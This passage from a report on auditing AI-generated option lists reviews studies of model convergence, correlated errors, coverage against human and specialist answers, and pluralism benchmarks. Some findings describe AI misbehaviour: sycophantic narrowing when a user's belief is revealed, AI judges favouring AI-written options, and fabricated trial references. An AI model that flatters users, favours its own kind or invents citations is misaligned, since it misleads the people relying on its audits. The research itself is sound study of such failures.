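Vega-Barbas and colleagues also calculated each model's dissent, which is 1 minus its average similarity to the other models in the run. Average dissent ranged from 0.082 to 0.118. Differences between models explained 47% of the variation in dissent and differences between clients explained 20%, so the models differed consistently, though within a narrow range.

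A model's size did not predict its dissent. The study included four pairs of larger and smaller models from the same product line. The smaller model dissented more in the Claude and Mistral pairs, and the larger one did in the Gemma and DeepSeek pairs. Models from the same line tended to have similar levels of dissent, but only five lines had two models.

Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral, was the most divergent in 35% of runs, followed by Llama 3.3 70B in 28% and GPT-4o in 20%. In an earlier test with the same clients but only three models, GPT-4o was the most divergent in 67% of runs. Its rank fell because how divergent a model is depends on which other models are in the panel. Suppose models A and B write similar texts and C writes something different. C is the outlier, but if two more models that resemble C are added to the panel, C becomes typical and A or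 B becomes the outlier.

An auditor who needs a rival for a particular menu should therefore measure how far each candidate is from the model that wrote the menu, not from a panel. Even that distance doesn't measure quality, because a divergent text may contain a good reading that the others missed or may just be worse. Models whose texts were unusually long or short for the run also scored as more divergent.

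### How similar two different ideas are

The best-known evidence that models converge comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. When two different models answered the same request, their answers were 71% to 82% similar on average, depending on the pair. Answers to different requests were only 10% to 20% similar. Two Qwen models even wrote the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page.

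*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison is too easy to pass. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format, so they will resemble each other more than answers to different requests do, even if their ideas are unrelated. Researchers need a better null, meaning the similarity expected when models are not repeating each other's ideas. The paper uses pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief.

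They measured this null using answers from 43 of the original models, shared by Jiang and colleagues. They sorted the answers by idea in two ways. For 15 requests, a language model assigned each answer a core idea. For 50 requests, software grouped the answers by their similarity scores. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 by the first method and 0.72 by the second. Jiang and colleagues had treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 20% of the different-idea pairs exceeded 0.8 by the first method and 32% by the second. One version of *Artificial Hivemind* concedes that its pairs of unrelated answers are "not a matched baseline".

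Some of the effect remains under the stricter null. In one of the original tests, which paired answers from the same model, 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs of different ideas. Between different models, though, similarity averaged 71% to 82%, and the lowest of these averages are about what different ideas would produce. Similarity scores alone therefore don't show that two models have the same ideas.

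The null also affects how to read the score of 1.69 for psychotherapy. If all 16 formulations had expressed different ideas but still had a pairwise similarity of 0.7, the largest eigenvalue would be (1 + 15 × 0.7)/16, or 0.72, and the other fifteen would be about 0.019 each, giving a Vendi Score of 3.9. The highest score the panel could realistically have reached may thus be closer to 4 than to 16. This is only an illustration, since the 0.7 comes from quite different requests. Formulations by human therapists would have provided a proper comparison, but Vega-Barbas and colleagues had none.

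Counting the ideas gives clearer evidence than measuring similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Jiang and colleagues had described such answers as two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues instead found one favorite and 36 less common comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Of the 12 topics they tried, time drew some of the least varied answers. The evidence still supports convergence on a favorite answer, but not the two clusters or the use of the 0.8 threshold to test whether two answers contain the same idea.

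### Exact matches and human answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided similarity thresholds by asking for one-word answers and counting exact matches. The census covered 105 models, many of them released in 2026, and 96 requests, such as "Name a tree". Most models answered each request eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to the tree request, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the answers when models were asked to pick a word. For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models with earlier surveys of American students. The most common answer in a category accounted for 69% of the models' answers on average, but only 36% of the students' first answers.

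A one-word answer is quite different from a list of options, because a list of ten trees can include other trees besides oak. But the models also agreed on second choices. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, they chose mustard 91% of the time. Two AI lists may therefore overlap well beyond their first entries.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared longer answers from models and people. The study used 390 requests in 13 languages, each with about three human answers, and sampled 23 open-weight models (models anyone can download) 50 times per request. Average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two different people. Switching models thus closed about half the gap between repeating one model and asking different people.

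That estimate is less certain than it looks. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. Davey and colleagues showed that length did not explain the similarity between answers from the same model, but they did not repeat the check for answers from different models. Some small models also looked unusually diverse in Japanese and Basque, but the researchers read their answers and found incoherent strings of characters. An auditor who picks the most divergent model without reading its answers could also mistake incoherent text for diversity.

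### Missing the same options

Leaving an option off a list is a kind of error, and researchers have studied shared errors more than shared omissions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. In another set of tests, with 349 models, errors matched more often when two models had the same developer, the same underlying architecture or a similar size. In both sets, more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

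Accuracy complicates such comparisons because good models agree often just by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions even if their errors were independent, since both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. A standard measure corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 91% of the questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined the measure for questions with several possible answers. The refined version doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement, and it accounts for the probability each model gave to each answer. Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers.

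Shared errors greatly reduce the value of extra votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between their errors, φ, was 0.391. For k judges, the number of independent votes is:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges this is 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2. Five judges already give almost 2, and with this correlation no number of judges could give more than 1/φ, or about 2.6.

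Pooling the models' lists loses fewer options than taking a majority vote, because a pooled list keeps an option that only one model proposed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 test, illustrates the difference. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, and someone still has to recognize the right one. Even so, an auditor should pool the models' options and let the judges screen them, because keeping only the options that most models proposed would remove the unusual ones that the audit is meant to find.

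The chance that two lists both miss an option depends on how much each list misses and on how strongly their omissions are correlated. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of options that each list misses, and ρ is the correlation, then:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) applied this formula to false claims that two models both accept as true. They tested 15 open-weight models by reading their internal states. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the internal states, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (8.4%). Each model's accuracy mattered more than how different the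 two models were.

The same may be true of lists. Suppose, as an invented example, that a menu and a rival list each miss half of the workable options. Both miss 34% of the options if the correlation is 0.36, about 32% if it is 0.26, and 25% if the lists are completely independent. If the rival list instead misses only 30% of the options, the share that both miss falls to 23%, even with a correlation of 0.36. This suggests that a longer list from a capable model can be worth more than a short list from an unusual one. Some of the extra options will be missing from the menu only because the menu had to be short, and the auditor should report this.

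### Choosing and prompting a second model

A second model is better at finding omissions than at ruling them out. Any workable option it proposes that isn't on the menu is an omission, no matter how alike the two models are. But if it proposes nothing new, the menu may still be incomplete, because both models may have missed the same options.

A model from another company is a sensible first choice for the rival list. Parikh compared models by the less common answers they shared. For 56 of 93 models, the closest match was from the same family, compared with 43 expected from the models' general tendency to give such answers. But Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer increased the rate of matching errors by only two to seven percentage points, so changing companies doesn't make two lists independent.

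Some models do differ from the rest. Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, asked 16 models for marketing ideas for 100 brands, repeating each request ten times. Mistral Large's ideas were consistently far from those of the other models, although its own ten answers to a request varied little. A model can therefore be a useful rival even if it repeats itself. Choosing an unusual model would probably have lowered quality only slightly, because blind comparisons by 678 marketing professionals implied that the best model would beat the worst only about 61% of the time.

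Those models are now old, and the result doesn't show which current model would differ most on flood protection. Other Mistral models were also unusual in the psychotherapy study and the one-word census. In the census, however, much of the difference came from random variation. Mistral Nemo looked far more conventional when Parikh counted only its most frequent answer in each category. It would be safer to try several models on a few past questions and choose the one that adds the most workable options to the menu.

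The auditor should ask the model for a list, since a request for one answer mostly produces the model's most common one. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors for time, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. Most of those answers came from five of the 15 models, so some models may need an explicit request for alternatives.

Asking for unusual ideas also helps, but less than the similarity scores suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model to consider what most language models would write and then choose a different approach. All five made the answers more varied by most measures. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance,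 and the share of answers that the language model could not classify roughly doubled. In the marketing benchmark, a request for "wild ideas" also made the models' answers less similar, but Bhat and colleagues did not count how many distinct ideas this added.

The models may also agree on what counts as unusual. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits, compared with four for the plain request, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Each wording seems to produce its own common answers, so asking in several different ways should turn up more options than repeating one request many times. Turning off a model's reasoning, the working-out it does before it answers, may also help. Doing so made answers less conventional for 22 of the 25 models where Parikh could try it, though the census did not test whether it would make a list of policy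 options worse.

The flood auditor could first give the second model the same plain request that produced the menu. Only the list from that request should be used in the overlap estimates, since asking a model to avoid obvious answers would distort them. In separate sessions, the auditor could then ask for options that move people or buildings, options that require no construction, and options that most models would leave out. The auditor can add any workable options to the pooled list.

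## Uses for a rope and contested questions: human answers as the yardstick

AI models tend to think of the same options, so an auditor may prefer to check an AI's list against answers from people. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) took thousands of human answers to open-ended tasks, such as naming uses for a rope, and measured how many of them five AI models also reached. It then measured how many a second, equally large sample of human answers reached. The second sample's score is a fair target for the models because no sample reaches every answer, so whether a model score of 60% is poor or excellent would depend on whether the second sample scored 90% or 50%.

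### Measuring coverage by distance

An auditor can match two short lists by hand. Matching 2,000 human answers with 2,000 model answers would take four million comparisons, so Yang and colleagues used software.

Yang and colleagues first split the human answers at random into two equal halves, a reference set and a comparison sample. An embedding model, the kind of software used to match GPT-4's product ideas, then gave every answer a position in a space where similar answers lie close together. To simplify the space, they kept only the directions that accounted for 90% of the variation among the reference answers.

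The matching rule is a distance. For each reference answer, the researchers found the distance to its 15th-nearest neighbor in the reference set. They took the median of these distances as a radius, ε, and drew a neighborhood of that radius around every reference answer. A model answer matches a human one if it falls within this neighborhood. Two measures follow:

LLM Coverage = reference answers with at least one model answer within ε ÷ all reference answers

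In-Boundary Rate = model answers within ε of at least one reference answer ÷ all model answers

The first is ordinary coverage, with human answers as the reference set. The second is the reverse of novelty, so if 94% of a model's answers fall inside the boundary, the other 6% match nothing in the human sample.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with four uses for a rope given by humans: lasso cattle, lasso cows and steer, create a swing, and wear it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, creating a swing and using the rope as a lash. The lasso suggestion matches both human lasso answers and the swing suggestion matches one more, so the model matches three of the four human answers, for a coverage of 3/4. Two of the model's three suggestions match a human answer, so its in-boundary rate is 2/3.

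Unlike coverage in the flood audit, coverage here counts a popular idea once for every person who had it. If an auditor merged the two lasso answers, the model would cover two of three distinct uses instead of three of four answers. The lash falls outside the boundary even though a rope makes a workable one, so an option outside the boundary can still be valid.

### How far the models fell short

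Besides the rope task, Yang and colleagues used a word-association test and Harry Potter fan fiction. In the word test, respondents list ten words that are as different from one another as possible, and each list counts as one answer. The table compares the average for the five models, each at two settings, with the result for the sample of human answers.

| Task | Answers per sample | Coverage, models | Coverage, people | In-boundary rate, models | In-boundary rate, people |
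|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 2,000 | 35.2% | 88.9% | 94.4% | 90.0% |
| Ten unrelated words | 500 | 38.6% | 89.4% | 97.7% | 93.0% |
| Fan fiction | 2,000 | 46.7% | 88.5% | 96.6% | 89.9% |

The models' answers covered less than half of the human answers, while an equal number of answers from other people covered almost nine-tenths. The models' answers were also more conventional, since only about 6% of their rope uses matched nothing in the reference set, compared with 10% of people's.

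On the rope task, 200 human answers covered 63% of the reference set, slightly more than the 62% covered by 2,000 answers from the best model. In the other two tasks, too, a tenth as many human answers covered more than the best model's full sample. An auditor choosing between a short list from many people and a very long one from a model of this kind would probably do better with the list from people.

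Raising the temperature from the low setting to the high one increased average coverage of rope uses from 21% to about 50% and lowered the in-boundary rate from 97% to 92%. Yang and colleagues call the answers outside the boundary arguably less useful, but they did not check whether these were poor uses or good ones that nobody in the human sample had mentioned.

Combining models helped less. The researchers mixed equal shares from all ten combinations of model and temperature, for a total of 2,000 rope uses. The mixture reached 56% coverage, less than the best single combination, but half of its answers came from the low-temperature settings, which did worse. Keeping all 20,000 answers raised coverage to about 74%, below the 89% that 2,000 human answers reached.

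The shortfall was largest for unusual answers. Yang and colleagues ranked the reference answers by how isolated they were from the rest. The best model reached 70% as many answers as people did across the whole rope task, but only 41% as many among the most isolated 30% of answers. For the word lists, the figures were 75% and 24%.

This matters less if unusual answers are usually worse. *Different Trajectories through Option Space in Humans and LLMs* cites research showing that people typically think of their best options first and their most idiosyncratic ones last. But both this finding and Kornish and Ulrich's ratings of business ideas are only averages.

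The method identifies each answer that a model missed, so researchers can look for patterns in those answers. In the fan fiction, 89% of the human passages that the best model reached named a Harry Potter character, compared with 60% of those it missed. The missed passages were about twice as likely to include characters from outside the series. These differences may arise partly because the models wrote short stories on request, while the human texts came from a website where fans publish for each other. The data also don't identify authors, so the same writer may appear in both human samples, which would make people's coverage look too high.

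Two people and two AI models judged 600 pairs of nearest neighbors to test how reliable distance is as a matching rule. On the rope task, they found clear similarity in 77% of the pairs that counted as matches and 23% of those that did not. If those pairs are typical, correcting for both kinds of error would lower the best model's coverage of rope uses only from 62% to about 57%. The method worked less well for fan fiction, where only 32% of the matched passages clearly shared an event. Flood options are short, like uses for a rope, so distance should work better for them than for stories.

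The size of the gap depends heavily on the radius. The models' average coverage of rope uses was 21% of people's when the radius was the 25th percentile of the neighbor distances, 40% when it was the median, and 76% when it was the 90th percentile. The models covered less than people at every radius and with all three embedding models that Yang and colleagues tried, so the evidence that a gap exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

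The bigger doubt is whether the results apply to stronger AI models. All five models tested were small open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The larger ones had no consistent advantage, but the range of sizes is too narrow to predict what a frontier model would do. Tests on contested questions include somewhat stronger models but measure coverage differently.

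### Whose answers belong in the reference set

Any use people suggest for a rope could go into the reference set. On a contested public question, people also disagree about which answers deserve consideration, so someone has to decide which ones a list of options should include.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed a standard for such questions. They borrowed the Overton window, a term from political science for the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. Their window contains every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A response is Overton pluralistic if it includes every answer in the window.

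This definition suits opinions better than practical options. Suppose many people in the flooding town want to dam the river in the next county. Their support puts the dam in the window, even though the town has no power to build it. Paying farmers upstream to let their fields flood might work, but if nobody has heard of the idea, nobody supports it or has gathered evidence for it. A reference set that contains only what people already favor will therefore leave out some of the options an audit is meant to find.

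Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the window by surveying people, grouping similar answers and removing the unreasonable ones. A further poll or a minimum level of support could settle which answers are unreasonable. They warn that a badly drawn window can create false balance by making a fringe view look as well supported as a common one. They suggest that one way to prevent this is to show how much support each answer has.

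The result also depends on who takes part in the survey. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of the field, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that researchers should state whose views define success, because a whole population, a country and a subgroup are different targets even when the data come from the same poll. In their hypothetical example, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still gets the overall figure of 50% right, but it is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

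If 2% of a town's residents live on its lowest street, a random sample of 100 residents will include about two of them, and the reference set may contain none of the terms on which people on that street would agree to move. The auditor could survey that street separately, but researchers have rarely done anything similar. Of the studies that met Wu and Bodhwani's criteria, only four measured Overton pluralism, and all four treated the population as a whole.

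Disagreement over the reference set can extend to facts. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 disputed claims from the online database Wikidata. The answer to each depends on which authorities one recognizes, and none of the four models they tested reliably acknowledged the disputes. If two agencies publish different flood maps, a model may therefore base its menu on one map and leave out options that make sense only on the other.

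### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this standard into a test called OvertonBench. They recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. The test used 60 questions, 15 of them political and the rest on matters such as family, work and religion. Each person answered three questions in their own words, then rated how well the responses of eight AI models represented their view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). Participants also voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

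Software grouped people whose agree and disagree votes tended to match, so the researchers did not have to define the viewpoints in advance. A response covered a group if the group's average rating of it was at least 4. The score is the share of groups that a response covered, averaged over the questions.

On gun control, the software found six groups of participants. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, one with 61% of the participants and one with 5%. It therefore scored 2/6, or 33%, when every group counts equally, and about 66% when each counts in proportion to its size. None of the other seven models covered any of the six groups.

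Over all 60 questions, the models covered 39% of the groups on average, with individual models ranging from 35% to 42%. When groups were weighted by size, the average was 48%. A response that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have had a weighted score of 52%, higher than seven of the eight models. Together, the eight models reached 69%, counting a group as covered if at least one model covered it.

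These scores are probably lower than those an auditor would get by checking whether each view was on the list. A response can mention stricter gun laws and still leave the people who want them feeling poorly represented. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that people who share a view don't always agree on whether a response represents it, which may be why the models often failed to cover even the largest group.

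The groups were also small. About 60 people answered each question, and the software divided them into about eight groups on average, so some groups had only a few members, or even one. A single generous rating could get such a group over the threshold, and with eight models there were eight chances for this to happen. The combined figure of 69% may therefore be somewhat too high. The groups were not completely distinct either, since people approved of 85% of the statements by members of their own group and 49% of those by others.

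A response can look neutral without covering more views. On the political questions, o4-mini covered the most groups, but an earlier study had ranked it the second most politically slanted model. A bland, centrist answer can avoid looking biased by leaving out everyone else's position. Similarly, a council might mistake a list of six moderate flood defenses for a balanced one.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues later tested three newer models on the political questions, using an AI judge in place of human raters. Grok-4 covered 35% of the groups, GPT-5.1 covered 33% and Gemini 3 Pro covered 19%. Human raters had scored the eight older models between 22% and 36% on the same questions. The judge's scores for those older models differed from the human scores by up to ten percentage points, so it can't reliably rank the newer models. Errors of that size would not hide a large improvement, though. All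 three newer models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

### Finding viewpoints in online discussions

Recruiting more than a thousand people for every audit would be expensive. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) presents PluralEval, a test that uses existing discussions instead. It draws on about 1,200 threads from Reddit forums on economics, politics and personal conflicts. Software splits the comments in each thread into single opinions, groups matching opinions and summarizes each group. An AI model then checks whether a response expresses each summarized view.

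In OvertonBench, the people who hold a view decide whether a response represents it, whereas in PluralEval an AI model decides whether the response contains the view. PluralEval is therefore closer to the flood audit's test of whether an option was included, and it costs less. But it depends on an AI matcher and on people who post on Reddit, who are more often male than the general population. An anonymous reviewer also objected that the test counts the views covered by several responses together, although a user normally sees only one.

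Another reviewer asked for evidence that people see high-scoring responses as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that this would be hard to test, because people would need to know all the viewpoints to judge how many a response covered. The readers of a pruned fault tree had the same difficulty.

The main finding, about flattery, is that models covered fewer of the views in the discussion when the request revealed what the user believed. An engineer who tells a chatbot that the council favors a flood wall may therefore get a narrower range of options than one who only asks how to prevent floods. The auditor can test for this by asking the same model again without mentioning the council's preference and comparing the two lists.

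### Why a longer list scores higher

Coverage has a weakness as a target, because adding an option to a menu can raise coverage but never lower it. The flood menu covers 60% of the ten workable options on the pooled list. A menu with all ten plus 40 useless options would cover 100%, but the council would be worse off.

Coverage therefore needs a second measure that falls when a list contains padding. PluralEval uses precision, which is the share of the views in a response that belong to the reference set. The two can be combined into a single score, F1:

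F1 = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

All six options on the flood menu are workable, so its precision is 100% and its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or 0.75. The padded menu's precision is 10/50, or 20%, and its F1 is 0.33.

Precision is safe to use only if the reference set is nearly complete. If the reference set held only human suggestions and nobody had thought of removable barriers at the bridge, the menu would lose points for including them. The same problem arises with the use of a rope as a lash. Wu and Bodhwani ask for evidence that each view is valid, meaning that people in the relevant population support it. For practical options, the basic audit's validity screen is a better test because it doesn't require a match with the reference set.

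Repetition is another way to pad a list. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, had to prevent it because they used coverage as a training reward, and training tends to reinforce any easy way to raise a score. Their matching rule pairs one generated view with one reference view if each is the other's closest match and the two are similar enough. It then removes both before matching the next pair, so rewording a view can't earn a second match. Under this rule, the suggestion to lasso cattle would match only one of the two human lasso answers, and coverage in the rope example would fall from 3/4 to 1/2.

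Fu and colleagues also reward uniqueness, which they calculate by grouping near-duplicates and dividing the number of groups by the number of views. A menu that listed raising the levees three times in different words, plus building a pumping station, would score 2/4. But neither rule stops a model from adding bad views that differ from one another, which would leave coverage unchanged and could raise the uniqueness score.

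Their reference set, which they describe as human perspectives, comes from a dataset that a machine generated and people later reviewed. A model that covers such a set well may mainly be matching what another model would produce. An auditor who wants a human yardstick should check that people wrote the answers and did not just approve them.

### AI judges and options that people wrote

Most of these tests use an AI model at some point to match or score answers, and an auditor with hundreds of options would probably want to do the same. The results suggest this is risky when the audit compares AI lists with human ones.

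OvertonBench used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge to predict how a person would rate a response, given that person's written view and their ratings of the other seven responses to the question. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging the person's other seven ratings gave an error of 0.70, so the judge was only slightly more accurate than that average.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues nevertheless report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human scores and the judge's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. But they replaced the human ratings for only one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each ranking were still human. Ranking all eight models by the judge's scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. Much of the disagreement is over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which humans ranked seventh and the judge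 ranked first. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. The human scores were close together, so some reshuffling was likely, but an auditor could not safely use this judge to decide which menu covers more.

AI models also make mistakes when they decide whether two views are the same. Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of their matcher's decisions, and the checkers agreed with 80% of them. Most of the errors were matches between views on the same topic that were subtly different. Mundada and colleagues argue that this does not affect comparisons between models, since the matcher accepts loose matches for all of them. That may be true, but the loose matches make every model's coverage look too high, and the case of Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows that a judge can favor one model over the rest.

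*PERSPECTRA* (2026), which draws on structured debates and Reddit discussions, found that leading models make the opposite error and overestimate the number of viewpoints. A model that splits one option into two can make a menu look less complete than it is. The models also misread concessions, in which a writer grants a point before arguing against it. If a menu includes the remark that a buyout would work but nobody would sell, an AI matcher might record the buyout as one of the options.

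The most worrying result for audits comes from *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which took 307 moral dilemmas with two options each and added two more options to each dilemma. One was a compromise that kept something important from both sides, and the other reframed the problem, for example by bringing in a new principle or an overlooked group of people. If the flooding town were choosing between a wall and a buyout, a compromise might be to build a shorter wall and buy out the houses it left exposed. A reframed option might be to ask the towns upstream to share responsibility for the river.

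People wrote the added options for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Human participants and 15 AI models then chose among the four options. The table shows how often they picked one of the two added options.

| Who chose | Added options by people | Added options by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Other closed models | 45.4% | 86.1% |
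| Open-weight models | 34.5% | 75.1% |
| All 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

People chose the added options about equally often regardless of who had written them, while the models chose them twice as often when GPT-5 had written them. Models from other companies showed almost the same gap, so it was not just GPT-5 favoring its own work.

Choi and colleagues call the contrast descriptive because people and GPT-5 wrote options for different dilemmas, which may explain some of the gap. The human choices make it less likely that GPT-5 got the dilemmas where a third way was more attractive, since people would probably have noticed that too. Choi and colleagues say they can't rule out a shared preference for the style of AI writing. The original two options may have added to the effect, because GPT-5 had rewritten them in many of the dilemmas. In those dilemmas, the human-written alternatives stood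 out from the AI-written text beside them, while GPT-5's did not.

The models may also have been responding to real quality. In a separate comparison of 100 cases, which added options by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open-weight Qwen model, GPT-5's compromises won 58% of their pairings and the human ones won 29%. Expert raters also gave GPT-5 higher marks, especially for explaining how a compromise would trade one aim against the other. The advantage was smaller for feasibility, where GPT-5's reframed options won 44% of their pairings, compared with 43% for the human ones and 59% for Claude's.

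Whatever the cause, an AI judge could distort an audit. Suppose a human panel and a second model each propose ten flood options that are not on the menu, and judges accept options at the rates in the table. People would keep about six from each list and find the two equally useful. An AI judge would keep about four of the panel's options and eight of the model's, so the auditor would conclude that the panel had found half as many omissions as the model. These numbers only illustrate the direction of the error, because choosing an action in a dilemma differs from screening a list.

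Hiding the source of each option, as the basic audit requires, may not prevent this, because the wording can still reveal the source. The auditor could first put every option into the same short, plain form, such as "buy out the houses on the lowest street," so that the judge doesn't favor an option for its polished explanation. None of these studies tested whether that removes the gap. The auditor should also keep the council's preference out of the judge's instructions. When Mundada and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 which of two opinions was more popular, its accuracy fell from 77% to 71% when the request revealed a user's belief.

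An AI judge can still save time by sorting a long pool and suggesting likely duplicates. But people should review every option it rejects or merges into another, especially those from the human panel, before the auditor calculates coverage.

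## Cancer treatments and air-battle plans: AI lists beside specialists' lists

Ordinary people's answers make a reasonable reference set for questions anyone can answer, such as how a rope could be used. Very few people can suggest a treatment for a rare cancer, so an auditor who wants a human rival list for that question has to ask specialists. Researchers have compared AI lists with specialists' lists in oncology, and the US Air Force has done so in battle planning. Most of these comparisons tested the AI against the specialists' answers, but an audit can't treat those answers as the standard because specialists also leave options out.

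### Ten invented cancer patients

At a hospital's tumor board, specialists from several fields agree on what to recommend for each cancer patient. A molecular tumor board handles tumors with unusual genetic changes, which treatment guidelines often don't cover. Benary, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Decision Support in Personalized Oncology*, invented ten patients with such tumors, with a total of 59 genetic alterations. One physician from the molecular tumor board at Berlin's Charité hospital listed treatment options for each patient. Four language models did the same when asked for possible targeted therapies (drugs that act on a particular alteration).

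The table compares the lists. The last column gives F1, which combines precision and coverage, using the expert's options as the reference set.

| List-maker | Alterations with at least one option | Median options per patient | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 21 | 4 | – |
| BioMed LM | 54 | 13 | 0.04 |
| Perplexity | 38 | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| ChatGPT | 37 | 7.5 | 0.17 |
| Galactica | 24 | 3 | 0.19 |

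The longer a model's list, the lower it scored. Benary and colleagues then combined the models' options in two ways. F1 rose to 0.29 when they kept only the options that at least two models had proposed. Coverage was highest, at 34%, when they kept only the options that came with a reference to a trial or paper, so even this combined list missed about two-thirds of the expert's options.

Of the 85 trial numbers that ChatGPT supplied as references, 27 belonged to no real trial. Members of the tumor board also saw the expert's list and the two combined AI lists without labels, and in 37 of 43 answers they preferred the expert's. They usually recognized the AI lists, so the comparison was not blind.

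But the board members also picked out two useful options that only the models had listed. One was antiandrogen therapy, which blocks male hormones, for a patient with salivary duct cancer. Tumors with this patient's two mutations usually carry the receptor that responds to those hormones. The expert had not suggested the therapy because the case description didn't include a tissue test for the receptor. That was a good reason not to recommend the drug yet, but testing for the receptor and considering the drug if the test was positive would still have been a workable option. An auditor should therefore let list-makers propose conditional options.

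The F1 scores counted both of these useful options as errors because they were not on the expert's list. The scores may also make the models look worse than they are. When Benary and colleagues scored established databases of cancer treatments against the same expert's list, the databases did only slightly better than the models. The information in these databases mostly differs from one to another, and interpreters of such cases often disagree, so a second expert might also have scored well below 1. The study had only one expert.

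All four models are now obsolete. When Benary and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4, F1 rose to 0.26 and only one of 17 trial numbers was false. Only 26 of GPT-4's 74 options had appeared among the older version's 85. A hospital that audits an AI tool would have to repeat the audit after each major update.

### What a board's decision leaves out

An invented case shows how much the choice of reference set matters. A board names two treatments for a patient, and a model names six, including one of the board's. Judges find both of the board's treatments workable, along with four of the model's five others, but the fifth is harmful.

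| Reference set | Model's coverage | Board's coverage | Model's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board's two treatments | 1/2, or 50% | 2/2, or 100% | 1/6, or 17% |
| All six workable treatments | 5/6, or 83% | 2/6, or 33% | 5/6, or 83% |

When the board's list is the reference set, the board always scores 100%, whatever it left out. The model's measured precision also falls, as it does with any incomplete reference set.

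A board's final decision is an even worse reference set than a list of its options, because it also leaves out everything the board rejected. Yim, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, treat listing options and making final recommendations as separate tasks. Before a meeting, the presenting doctor may list options to consider. Afterward, the patient's record usually contains only what the board recommended. In the two sets of records where the researchers counted recommendations, boards made 1.8 to 1.9 per case on average, while the models typically made three or more. The records can't show whether a board had rejected a model's extra suggestion or never thought of it.

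Some of the extra suggestions were clearly bad. In one case, the board thought lymphoma unlikely and planned to follow the patient with MRI scans, but a model recommended whole-brain radiation for advanced lymphoma. Oncologists also complained that the models' lists omitted key next steps, so a list can be too long and still be incomplete.

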